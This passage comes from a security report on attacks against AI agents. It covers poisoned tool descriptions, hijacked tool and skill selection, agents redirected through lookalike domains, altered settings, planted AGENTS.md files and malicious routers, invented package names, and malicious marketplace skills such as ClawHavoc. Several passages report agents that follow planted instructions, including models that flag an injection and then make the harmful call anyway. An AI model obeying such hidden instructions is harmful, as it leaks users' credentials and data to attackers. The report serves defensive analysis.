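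Wang and colleagues tested 16 models, four of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 20 settings. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, ranging from 5.1% against Qwen3-14B without reasoning to 72.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered a detail of a call the user wanted, as in the confirmation email example, succeeded most often (46.7%). Attacks that slipped an unrelated action into a task succeeded 26.7% of the time. The researchers suggest that a changed parameter is harder to notice because the user expects the call itself.

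Models almost never refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the highest refusal rate, refused less than 3% of the time. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the instruction, but in 18.9% of failures it called the poisoned tool itself. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack because it is less stealthy, but a company is unlikely to consider it a successful defence.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they are better at following instructions. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for all four sizes of Qwen3, which is fairly strong evidence that reasoning increases vulnerability. The evidence about size is much weaker. With reasoning on, the rates for the models with 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion parameters were 41.8%, 27.1%, 58.5% and 50.6%, so vulnerability did not rise steadily with size. Comparisons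 between developers also provide little support, since attacks succeeded about twice as often against Phi-4, a fairly small Microsoft model, as against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The claim may still be partly true of the weakest models. A weak model might "resist" an attack because it cannot follow a two-step instruction, and it would lose this protection as it improved. But this would not imply that the strongest models are the easiest to fool.

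### Results on models from 2026

Tests on newer models do not support the claim about capability as a general rule, though *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) still repeated it in November.

Shaikh and Montaruli ran the most thorough of these tests in July 2026. They combined 18 models with 11 frameworks and with OpenAI's API used directly, and tried 45 attack scenarios on each combination. Their software actually carried out the tool calls, and a decoy server recorded whether it received a planted secret. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of all scored trials, and in 27.2% of those for the 26 direct tool poisoning scenarios.

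The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Attack success rates ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Attacks succeeded much less often against Anthropic's newer models than its older ones, with rates of 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Mistral's rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for its successor, Mistral Large 3. Neither capability nor release date explains this pattern. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely cause is the developers' investment in safety training, but they add that some models' training may have included similar attacks, because the scenarios came from published techniques. A new technique might therefore succeed more often than these figures suggest.

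Refusals are no longer rare either. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 trials, and the attack succeeded in eight. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in ten trials, and in four of those the model identified the tool description as a prompt injection but made the harmful call anyway. A company that searches its logs for such warnings would also need to check what the agent did next.

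The headline rate combines outcomes of different severity. The decoy server received the secret in only 12.1% of the successful attacks and a request without the secret in another 23.0%. In the remaining 64.9%, the agent called a tool as the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the decoy. Those calls could still do harm in a real attack, because most of them went to a tool on the malicious server. The researchers had built that tool to record the call and send nothing, whereas a real attacker would have built it to keep the data.

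A single attack success rate means little outside the test that produced it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in Shaikh and Montaruli's study. The two studies used different attacks and surrounding software, and may have used different versions of the model. Shaikh and Montaruli also did not measure how often each model completed the ordinary task without an attack, so a model that used tools badly in their set-up would have looked secure.

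*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 25 kinds of attack, but its term "tool shadowing" could mislead readers who know Invariant Labs' use of it. In *COPEX*, the term means that a malicious server registers a tool that hides a legitimate one, which succeeded in only 0.7% of trials. Shadowing in Invariant Labs' sense is closer to what *COPEX* calls "parameter poisoning", where a description redirects or changes what the user asked for, and this succeeded in 43.0% of trials.

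Parameter poisoning never worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and always worked on Gemini 3.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed the hostile description in 66.7% of trials, compared with 20.0% for the older GPT-4.1. This fits the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the results for Anthropic's models contradict it. Each rate comes from only 15 trials, so small differences between models mean little.

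*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models. Attacks that depended on how a description was worded became up to 18 percentage points less successful on average, although two of the five did not change. Attacks that needed only the presence of a malicious tool still worked at least 94% of the time. Better judgement about suspicious wording evidently does not stop an agent from using whatever tool is available.

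### Making the agent choose the attacker's tool

The invoice agent has only three tools, but an agent with access to thousands cannot read every description, so a program called a retriever narrows them down first. It converts the user's request and each description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then keeps the k descriptions most similar to the request, often five. The model reads those and picks a tool. An attacker's tool has to be selected at both steps, and a description that does well at one step may do badly at the other.

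*Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called ToolHijacker. It assumes that the attacker knows what sort of task to target and can publish a tool that ends up in the agent's library. The attacker cannot see the other tools, the users' requests or the number of tools the retriever passes to the model, and cannot query the retriever or the model. The attacker therefore builds a substitute system and uses it to develop the tool's description. One part of the description is written to resemble likely requests, and the other to make the model select the tool.

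Without an attack, GPT-4o chose a suitable tool every time from a library of 199 tools and 98.14% of the time from a library of 9,650. After Shi and colleagues added one malicious tool, GPT-4o chose it in 96.43% of cases with the small library and 85.14% with the large one. Seven older attacks, adapted for comparison, had success rates between 0.43% and 37.29% on the small library, though one reached 80.00% on the large one.

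In a separate test on one task, the attack worked best with both parts. With only the part written for the retriever, the malicious tool always made the shortlist, but GPT-4o picked it just 5% of the time. With only the persuasive part, it made the shortlist 65% of the time and GPT-4o picked it in 63% of cases. With both parts, GPT-4o picked it 99% of the time. All eight models in the study are now old, and Shi and colleagues chose the seven target tasks for each library themselves.

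A cruder attack also works on skills. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, took 100 skills from ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, and assumed an attacker who can edit a skill's main text file but not its code. They made copies that did the same job and added one sentence to each copy's description. The sentence exaggerated the skill's abilities, urged the agent to use it, or claimed that it was well maintained or trustworthy. They then offered an agent the original and the copy together.

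The agent picked the copy with the altered description in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected if it had no preference. All four models in the study favoured the copy. Each altered description was one sentence longer than the original, which may account for part of the effect. The added sentences were ordinary sales talk, and an honest publisher might write something similar.

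Saha and colleagues also tested whether adding a short text to a skill could raise its position in search results. The altered skill competed against only 20 skills from the same category, so an average skill would reach the top ten about half the time. When the attacker could see the retriever's scores and adjust the text to them, the altered skill reached the top ten in 80% of cases. When the attacker could see only the scores of a different retriever and adjusted the text to those, the figure was about 50%. Including downloads in the ranking gave limited protection, as altered skills with an average number of downloads still beat the originals in 74.14% of cases.

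The May study tested search and selection separately, while *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng and colleagues, October 2026) tested them together. The attacker copies an existing skill, uses a language model to rewrite its name and description, and publishes the result. An attack succeeds only if the copy reaches a shortlist of five and the agent then selects it. If the agent chose at random from the shortlist, the attack would succeed at most 20% of the time. With GPT-5.4, it succeeded 74.24% of the time on average, compared with about 39% for the best earlier method. Success rates for four other models from 2026 ranged from 60.00% to 86.06%. Reranking or scanning the skills reduced the GPT-5.4 average only to 63.33%.

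Newer models thus seem to have made less progress against biased selection than the best of them have against hidden instructions. The comparison is imperfect, since Wen and colleagues tested no Claude model, but the result makes sense because a flattering description contains nothing for the model to refuse. The rest of a skill's metadata doesn't help much either. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) examined 1.43 million skills and found that over 99% had a name and a description, but only 20.12% gave a version and 11.25% a licence. More than a quarter shared their description with at least one other skill.

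None of these three studies measured harm after the agent chose a tool. Picking a converter whose description is exaggerated but not malicious may make the agent's work slightly worse, whereas a malicious converter would get the invoices. Companies that let agents search an open marketplace are the most exposed. Most of this research does not apply to companies that name a single converter in the agent's configuration, although a lookalike name could still trick whoever writes the configuration.

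### What the rates mean for a company

Researchers in this field measure every success rate on the assumption that the malicious description has already reached the agent. Birhan and colleagues warn that their rates do not measure real-world exploitability, which also depends on how common attacks are, what access they need and what they cost. There is little evidence on how common poisoned descriptions are. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan that found tool poisoning in 5.5% of 83 randomly sampled servers. That is only four or five servers, and a scanner's warning does not prove that anyone intended harm.

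An attack with a low success rate may still work consistently against a particular agent. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice and got the same verdict in 93.5% of cases, so success seems to depend mainly on the combination of model, software and wording, and much less on luck. An attacker who finds a wording that works on the invoice agent can expect it to keep working each day when the agent rereads the description.

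Requiring approval for each call would help if the person could see the full call. In Invariant Labs' mail experiment, someone who saw it would have had a fair chance of noticing the wrong recipient, but in the first experiment Cursor's dialog hid the text that contained the stolen key. Approval is also weakest against shadowing, because the request comes from a tool the user trusts, when the user expects it. An employee who confirms two hundred payment emails a day will probably not check every address.

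Filters can miss attacks and flag harmless descriptions. A simple scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli wrote rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because these mentioned another tool by name. Birhan and colleagues used a language model as the filter. Scanning both the user's request and the text from tools cut the average success rate across eight kinds of attack from 80.6% to 41.2%. But the filter made no clear difference to parameter poisoning, which succeeded in 11 of 20 trials without it and 12 of 20 with it. Though these trials are too few to settle whether the filter helps, the average doesn't show its poor result against the attack to which the invoice agent is most exposed.

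Saha and colleagues added plainly harmful instructions to 94 skills and ran them through their own version of ClawHub's checks. The checks passed none as clean, but they rated about 32% as only "suspicious", and a policy like ClawHub's would still have let users install those. When the researchers disguised the instructions, between 36.5% and 100% of the skills avoided a blocking verdict, depending on the method. The worst result came from a reviewer that read only the beginning of long files.

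Laboratory rates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, and the gap between 0.4% and 49.7% is wide enough to influence which model a company buys. But a company cannot use them to predict how many incidents it will have. No study here tracked working agents over time under companies' own approval rules and filters and counted the attacks that got through.

A company also cannot assume that its software suppliers have dealt with the problem. Shaikh and Montaruli reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain, which makes the most widely used framework in the study, answered that its library was not the right place for validation. Microsoft argued that the attacker must already control an MCP server, and that its documentation for the AutoGen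 framework describes such servers as trusted. That is reasonable when a company wrote the server itself. But the invoice agent's converter comes from an outside firm, so someone at the company has to read the tool's whole description to decide whether to trust it.

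## Redirection of agents to malicious endpoints

Redirection occurs when an agent, or the software around it, connects to a party other than the one its owner intended. Reading a tool's whole description does little good if the agent then connects to the wrong server. An agent has several endpoints, the network addresses to which its software sends requests. An agent that processes invoices, for example, needs one for the language model and one for each remote server. An attacker who substitutes their own address receives whatever the agent sends there, often including the credential it uses to identify itself to the service, and also writes the response the agent gets back.

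Redirection can happen without any manipulation of the model. In several of the cases below, ordinary software connects to the wrong endpoint before the model processes any text, so even a model that ignored every hidden instruction would not have prevented them.

There are four main routes:

| Route | What the agent or its owner trusts | What the attacker gains | What the user would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
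| False names | A name that looks right | Data and credentials meant for the real service, or code running on the user's machine | Usually nothing, unless they check the spelling |
| Altered settings | Files in the folder where the agent starts | Model traffic, login tokens, or a hostile server among the agent's tools | A changed line in a file that few people open |
| Supplied or outdated addresses | An address that a server sends, or a domain on an approved list | Control of the user's machine, or company data | At most a login page that fails to open |
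| Intermediaries | A relay that should pass traffic on unchanged | The whole conversation, and the power to rewrite tool calls | Very little, since the answers may still come from the real model |

### What encryption guarantees

Most of these connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind web addresses that begin with "https". When the invoice agent contacts the converter, the converter's machine presents a certificate showing that it controls the domain name in the address. The two sides then agree on keys that prevent anyone on the network between them from reading the traffic or changing it undetected.

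Encryption protects the connection to the domain in the address, whoever owns that domain. An attacker who registers a lookalike of the converter's domain can get a genuine certificate for it, because the issuer of a basic certificate checks only that the applicant controls the domain. The agent then sends invoices to the attacker over a valid encrypted connection. Encryption can also make the theft harder to detect, because the company's network monitoring cannot read the stolen invoices unless it decrypts outgoing traffic.

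### False names for services and agents

Suppose the developer who sets up the invoice agent copies the converter's address from a forum post, and the address has an extra letter. An attacker owns that domain and runs a server there that passes each scan to the real converter and returns the real text, so the accounts staff have no reason to complain. The attacker keeps the API key for the company's converter account and a copy of every invoice, and can wait for a large invoice before changing a bank account number. To discover this, somebody would have to compare the configured address with the official one letter by letter.

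An attacker can also impersonate the whole service by publishing a marketplace listing with the converter's name, logo and tool list but a different server address. Marketplaces already have so many duplicate listings that another would hardly stand out.

Agents that work with other agents have the same problem with agent cards. An A2A card describes an agent's skills and gives the address for requests and the kind of credentials the agent accepts. Suppose the invoice agent sends foreign invoices to a tax agent that it finds in a directory. An attacker may publish a card that exaggerates the tax agent's skills, much like a persuasive tool description, or may copy the card of a tax agent that the company already uses and change only the address. The client cannot detect the copy from the skill descriptions, because they match the original word for word. It has to know beforehand which domain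 the real tax agent uses or whose key should have signed the card. A2A supports signed cards but does not require them.

Evidence that criminals forge agent cards is scarce, and OWASP's launch post names no real case of an attack on messages between agents.

### Package names that models invent

A language model that writes code sometimes names a package that does not exist. An attacker can register that name, so that when a programmer or agent tries to install the package, the attacker's code runs instead of the installation failing. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting". Unlike typosquatters, who wait for a person to misspell a name, slopsquatters can run the same models as their victims and collect the invented package names in advance.

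*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024) reported the first large measurement of package names invented by language models. The study gave coding tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the tasks were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The package names came from any installation commands in the output and from each model's answers when asked which packages its code needed and which the original task needed. A name counted as invented if it was missing from lists of all PyPI and npm packages made in January 2024.

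The models named 2.23 million packages, and 440,445 of these (19.7%) did not exist. The invented packages had 205,474 different names. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named on average, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

An invented name is useful to an attacker only if the model produces it again for somebody else. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can easily tell these two groups apart by repeating a few queries.

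These rates measure what models suggest, and only some of those suggestions lead directly to a download. Installation commands appeared in just 7% of the output, so most of the names must have come from asking the models what to install.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated the experiment in April 2026 with the same prompts and five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models invented between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the packages they named. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.80%, far below the average for open models in 2024. The best commercial models had not improved in two years. The comparison is rough, though, because Churilov took names from the code itself, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

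All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one could reach customers of several AI companies at once. The registries block some invented names. When Churilov disclosed an earlier, longer version of the list, PyPI's security team replied that outsiders could register 41 of the Python names on it, and the security firm Socket judged that they could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names.

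Churilov also found that six months later, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1.1%). One of these packages contained malware, one was empty, and one was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Nobody inspected the other 22. Security researchers reserve such names too, so between one and 23 of the registrations could be attacks. The models also recommended at least 23 packages that had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

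The list of shared names was accidentally public for those six months, with no visible effect on registrations. But the test was so small that Churilov would probably have missed any effect smaller than a rise in the share of registered names from about 1% to about 10%.

Neither study tested agents that can search a registry before they install anything. Such an agent would avoid unregistered names, but it would find the attacker's package in the registry and might take that as confirmation that the package is legitimate. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reports this problem with a detector for Python code written by models on a programmer's own machine. The detector first checks whether each package exists, then uses a classifier to judge the package's name and registry details. Half of the names it flagged already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so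 the existence check alone would have passed them. These lookalikes were not necessarily malicious, but an attacker's package would pass the same check.

Invented package names are a threat to the coding agents that the company's developers use, perhaps to build the invoice agent, but not to the invoice agent itself, which installs nothing.

### Altered settings

Coding agents read two kinds of file from the folder where a user starts them. Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md, contain directions for the model on how to work on a project. Settings files specify which MCP servers the software around the model uses, which commands it runs automatically and, in some products, where it sends requests to the model. Both often come with the code, so anyone who can change a shared repository may be able to change them.

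The security firm Check Point disclosed two such flaws in Claude Code in February 2026, and Anthropic has fixed both. The more direct example of redirection, CVE-2026-21852, let a repository's settings change the address to which Claude Code sent its model requests, without any decision by the model. Claude Code sent requests before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so an attacker could obtain the user's API key before the user saw the question. The other flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a repository approve its own MCP servers, so Claude Code did not ask the user whether to enable them.

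Forkast describes an earlier Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in which attackers add a harmless server configuration to a project, wait for someone to approve it, then replace it with a malicious one.

Attackers have since used project settings against real companies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, covers a group that Google links to North Korea. KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026), a German article about the report, describes how the group attacked cryptocurrency firms in North America and Europe. The attackers posed as recruiters and lured employees to fake meeting pages, which told them to run a supposed diagnostic script. They then got into the firms' internal code repositories and edited the Claude Code settings there. After that, anyone who opened one of these projects in Claude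 Code automatically downloaded a backdoor.

The attackers were already inside the company when they changed the settings, which they used to spread from one machine to the next. A developer might distrust a stranger's repository but has little reason to distrust one that belongs to their own company.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attack that gets the agent to change its own settings. The firm's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's machine from installing function-color, a known malicious npm package. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the machine's Downloads folder, where someone had started the agent. According to the article *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented the installation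 as tool setup to be done before the user's task. Nobody could determine how the file got there.

Forever Security suspects that malicious text files arrive through the web, because a page can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking and can choose its name and contents. Operating systems require the user's approval before running a downloaded program, but they do not apply this check to text files, because text was harmless until agents began to treat some of it as instructions.

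The planted file leads the agent to rewrite its own configuration, after which the agent can install malware or hand over its login token. An attacker could also use this access to redirect the agent. Adding a server to the settings would give the agent hostile tool descriptions in every later session. Changing the address for model requests would send the attacker the next request and its credential, much as in the API key flaw in Claude Code. The agent makes either change with the user's permissions, so the settings file looks as if the user had edited it.

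Forever Security reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code, using the attacker's original file on an isolated machine for the Codex test. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. This shows that the attack works, but the evidence on how many companies it threatens is weaker. The firm's report states that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, but its summary for managers says only that half have employees who use such assistants, which is much less alarming. A customer with thousands of employees may also count because one person ran an agent in that folder once. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the firm sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

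The firm also says in its summary that the attack works without anyone making a mistake. This is true of the download, but somebody still has to start a coding agent in a folder full of files from the internet. The firm argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because the agents work as designed, but the design itself seems to need changes. The agent could treat instruction files in the Downloads folder as untrusted, or ask the user before it edits its own settings.

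### Addresses that a server supplies

Remote servers normally cannot reach the user's machine, but in 2025 a flaw in a small program called mcp-remote removed that protection.

Some hosts could connect only to local servers, so developers used mcp-remote as a bridge. It runs on the user's machine, where the host treats it as a local server, and relays messages between the host and a remote server. If the remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of the login page, which mcp-remote opens in a browser through the operating system. In July 2025, the software security company JFrog found that mcp-remote did not check this address properly, so a hostile server could send text that the operating system would run as a command.

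JFrog rated CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in mcp-remote, 9.6 out of 10 in severity. On Windows, a malicious server could use it to run any command, while on macOS and Linux JFrog demonstrated more limited control. Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. By then the package had been downloaded more than 437,000 times, though downloads are a poor measure of how many people used it.

To exploit the flaw, an attacker first had to get the user to connect to a malicious server, or intercept an unencrypted connection to a legitimate one. A lookalike domain or a fake marketplace listing would have been enough to get the user to connect. A fake converter would have received the invoice agent's invoices even without the flaw, but the flaw meant it could also take over the user's machine during login, before the agent had called any tools. The user might have noticed that the login page did not open, and would probably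 have tried again.

### A domain that changed hands

Some agents can send data only to addresses on an approved list. ForcedLeak, a weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce platform, shows how such a list can go out of date. Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, described the weakness in September 2025.

Salesforce's Agentforce runs agents that work with a company's customer records. Many Salesforce customers have a public web form that adds enquiries directly to those records. Noma's researchers submitted such a form with instructions hidden in its description field, which accepts long text. When an employee later asked the agent to handle the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions, collecting customer data and putting it in the address of an image. To display the image, a browser would request it from the server named in that address, which would send the data to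 that server.

Salesforce had anticipated this sort of leak and allowed images only from listed domains. But the registration of one listed domain had lapsed, and Noma bought it for about five dollars. The list was presumably accurate when Salesforce wrote it, but it identified domains only by name, so the domain remained approved after its owner changed. The employee would have seen an ordinary reply about an ordinary enquiry, and the security software would have detected only a connection to an approved address.

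Salesforce has since recovered the domain and tightened controls on the addresses to which Agentforce can send data. ForcedLeak started as a prompt injection and would have failed if the model had ignored the form's hidden instructions. The allowlist was meant to protect data when the model followed such instructions. Companies that use outbound allowlists therefore have to check periodically who owns the listed domains, as well as whether the list is short enough.

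### Proxies hidden in shared agents

A proxy is a server that receives traffic and forwards it to its destination. Programmers use proxies for legitimate purposes such as logging an agent's requests, so many agent frameworks let them replace the model's usual address with a proxy's.

In June 2025, Noma Security published AgentSmith, a demonstration of an attack through LangSmith, a service for building and testing language model applications. LangSmith includes a public collection of prompts and agents shared by users. Noma showed that someone could share an agent there with a proxy address already in its settings. Anyone who tried the agent would send their requests through that proxy, including their OpenAI API key, their prompts and any files they uploaded. The proxy's owner could also change the replies. LangChain, which runs LangSmith, fixed the problem in November 2024, about a week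 after Noma reported it, and now warns users who copy an agent with a custom proxy.

A single trial would expose one conversation and one key. The damage would be worse if a company copied the agent into its own systems and used it for daily work, because all traffic between the agent and the model would then go through the proxy. The agent's prompt could be well written and its tools harmless, and someone who reviewed only these would miss the attack because the proxy's address is in the model settings. The user would still get good answers from the model they had asked for.

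### Routers between the agent and the model

Companies use other intermediaries knowingly. A model router, also called a relay, accepts requests at one address and passes them to several model providers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, list its main attractions as lower prices, convenient payment and access to models that are unavailable in the user's region. Routers are popular with programmers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of New API, a software template for setting up a router. A company that chooses a router intends only to reach the model provider through it, but may reach something else.

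An ordinary router has to read a request to pass it on. The agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which decrypts the request, chooses a model provider and opens a second encrypted connection to it. The router's operator can therefore read everything that passes through, even if both connections are secure. The reply returns the same way. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou et al., 2026) reports that no cryptographic check from the provider protects the reply along the whole route, so the agent cannot tell whether it has received what the model wrote.

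Redirection is especially dangerous for agents because the model's reply may be a tool call. Suppose the invoice agent reaches its model through a malicious router. The model reads an invoice correctly and issues a call to the database tool to record the supplier's bank account, but the router changes the account number before passing the call on. The format is still valid, so the agent's software runs the call, and in the company's logs the wrong number looks like the model's error. A safer model would not prevent this, because the attack involves no prompt injection and changes the call after the model has produced it.

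If the model provider signed each reply, the client could detect changes made by the router, but the router could still read the traffic. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a router that decrypts traffic only inside a sealed part of the processor and lets the client verify the software running there before sending anything.

Liu and colleagues measured how often routers misbehave. They bought access to 28 routers from online shops, including some on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they opened an account on each router, ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox and carried out every tool call that came back. They also exposed bait to the routers, such as login keys for Amazon's cloud service that raised an alarm when used.

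Nine of the 428 routers (2.1%), including one paid router, inserted malicious code into tool calls. Seventeen routers used the Amazon keys, and another took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose private key the researchers had planted. Credential theft was about twice as common as tampering, and it leaves no trace in the replies.

Two routers hid their tampering. One behaved properly for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that were working on projects written in Rust or Go and ran commands without asking for approval. A person is least likely to see an altered command in such sessions. A company that tested either router for an afternoon, with somebody watching each step, could easily approve it.

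A trustworthy router can also pass traffic to a malicious one. The company knows only the router it has configured, but that router's operator may buy access from another, whose operator may do the same. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays and waited for others to find them. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that strangers made more than 40,000 unauthorised attempts to use these relays, which then became part of other people's routes. The relays handled about two billion tokens of text. The traffic included 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, which exposed 99 credentials to the researchers. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was running commands without approval. The researchers could have taken over any of the machines in those 401 sessions, and the owners had probably never heard of the relay.

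A later study by Wu and colleagues found no confirmed cases of injected content. They sent harmless coding and setup questions to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and screened 3,332 responses for dangerous packages, commands and addresses. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tools, but none did so when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. The researchers do not accuse the operators of malice, and a client that enforced its own restrictions would have rejected those calls.

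The two studies are compatible. Even if 2.1% of all relays inject code, a sample of 20 would contain none of them about two times in three. Wu and colleagues also looked at a more reputable part of the market. Most relays in their sample had to have public prices, an English interface and payment by credit card or PayPal, whereas nearly all the routers in the earlier study were free. They sent single requests without real credentials or running tools, which would not have exposed either of the two routers that hid their tampering.

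Wu and colleagues did find that answers to factual questions differed measurably from the official model's at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Some of the cheap relays may have used a weaker model, but altered instructions or settings could have the same effect. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. The extra tokens could be hidden instructions that the relay adds to each request or false accounting, and customers cannot tell which.

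Neither study covers the large commercial gateways that a big company would probably choose, or gateways that companies run themselves, so the 2.1% figure does not apply to them. Running its own gateway spares a company the outside operator, but the gateway still holds the keys and reads all the traffic. An attacker who compromises its software, as happened to LiteLLM in March 2026, gets the same access as a malicious router.

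## Malicious skills and packages in public marketplaces

Unlike redirection, this kind of attack depends on somebody choosing the malicious skill or package, usually from a marketplace where it appears to do a useful job. The components described below were malicious from the day they were published, except for an extension for the code editor Cursor, which an attacker altered on its way to users.

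### Harm written in plain language

A malicious skill can do damage without the hostile code that a malicious npm or PyPI package relies on, because the agent carries out the skill's written instructions with whatever permissions the user has given it. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill that contained no hostile code for this purpose but told the agent to blind-copy messages to an outside address without asking or telling the user. If the invoice agent loaded this skill, the messages would pass through the company's mail server as ordinary mail from an authorised account.

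Another skill in the same study forbade the agent from using its function for asking the user questions. A third was a copy of a genuine skill for making presentations, with three lines added to the original 484. The added lines instructed the agent to run a "backup" script, which uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

The short description at the top of a skill deserves as careful a review as the instructions below it. Li and colleagues point out that a hostile instruction in the description can affect an agent that never uses the skill, because agents load descriptions at startup.

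Most of the malicious skills found so far are cruder than these. *MalSkillBench* (2026) classified 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, and found that 607 (86.3%) asked the user or the agent to install a fake prerequisite first. In these cases, the skill's text only has to get ordinary malware onto the machine. *MalSkillBench* describes most of the sample as familiar supply chain abuse in a new format, but warns that the sample reflects a few large campaigns.

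### The ClawHavoc campaign

The largest of these campaigns hit ClawHub in early 2026, when anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there. The security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the site and judged 341 malicious (*ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, 2026). Of these, 335 used nearly identical methods, and Koi named that campaign ClawHavoc. Koi sells software that checks what employees install, and it launched a free skill scanner in the same post. It also published the name of every skill it flagged, so others could check the list.

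The skills were advertised as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or keeping software up to date. Seventeen were advertised as connecting an agent to Google Workspace, which makes them the most likely to attract a company's employees. The documentation looked professional and listed a helper program that the user had to install first. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which automated virus scanners cannot open. On a Mac, the user had to paste a command into the terminal. The Mac version installed Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It takes saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

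A person could follow the instructions, so the attackers didn't need to fool the agent. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, a report from the emergency response team of a Chinese antivirus company, suggests that technically skilled people were good targets. They are used to installing extra components to get AI tools running, and they are less wary of what they find in a developer community than of an email attachment.

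The other six malicious skills Koi found used different methods. Two hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code for searching a prediction market, and normal use of the skill opened it. One, a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file, including its API keys, to an outsider. The last three prompted users to install a fake login tool.

Accounts of ClawHavoc date it anywhere from January to March 2026, mostly because they refer to different events. Antiy CERT's timeline and Koi's later update give this sequence:

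- On 27 January, somebody uploaded the first malicious skill.
- On 31 January, seven accounts uploaded 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from one account.
- On 1 February, Koi disclosed the campaign.
- On 3 February, the OpenClaw community announced that it had removed the skills, although some remained online.
- By 5 February, Antiy CERT had counted 1,184 malicious packages.
- On 16 February, Koi raised its own count to 824, in a marketplace that had grown to more than 10,700 skills.

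ClawHavoc's start date depends on whether the campaign includes the three skills with the fake login tool. Koi lists them separately, but their Mac version fetched its malware from the same server as the main campaign. They appear to be among the earliest uploads that Antiy CERT recorded, so if they belong to ClawHavoc, it began on about 27 January. Otherwise, the first clear sign of it is the mass upload four days later.

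Antiy CERT counted 1,184 malicious packages across ClawHub's history, including ones the site had already removed. Later papers, including one by Li and colleagues, give this figure as the size of ClawHavoc, but Antiy's samples include the weather tool, which Koi considers unrelated to ClawHavoc. The packages came from 12 accounts, two of which published 1,067 (90%).

*SKILLLITE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, cites a third figure from Cisco, which in March put the campaign at over 800 skills, or roughly 20% of the marketplace. In mid-February, Koi's count of 824 was only 7.7% of the marketplace. Cisco's percentage implies a marketplace of about 4,000 skills, so it may combine a later count of malicious skills with an earlier count of all skills.

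### The study of 98,380 skills

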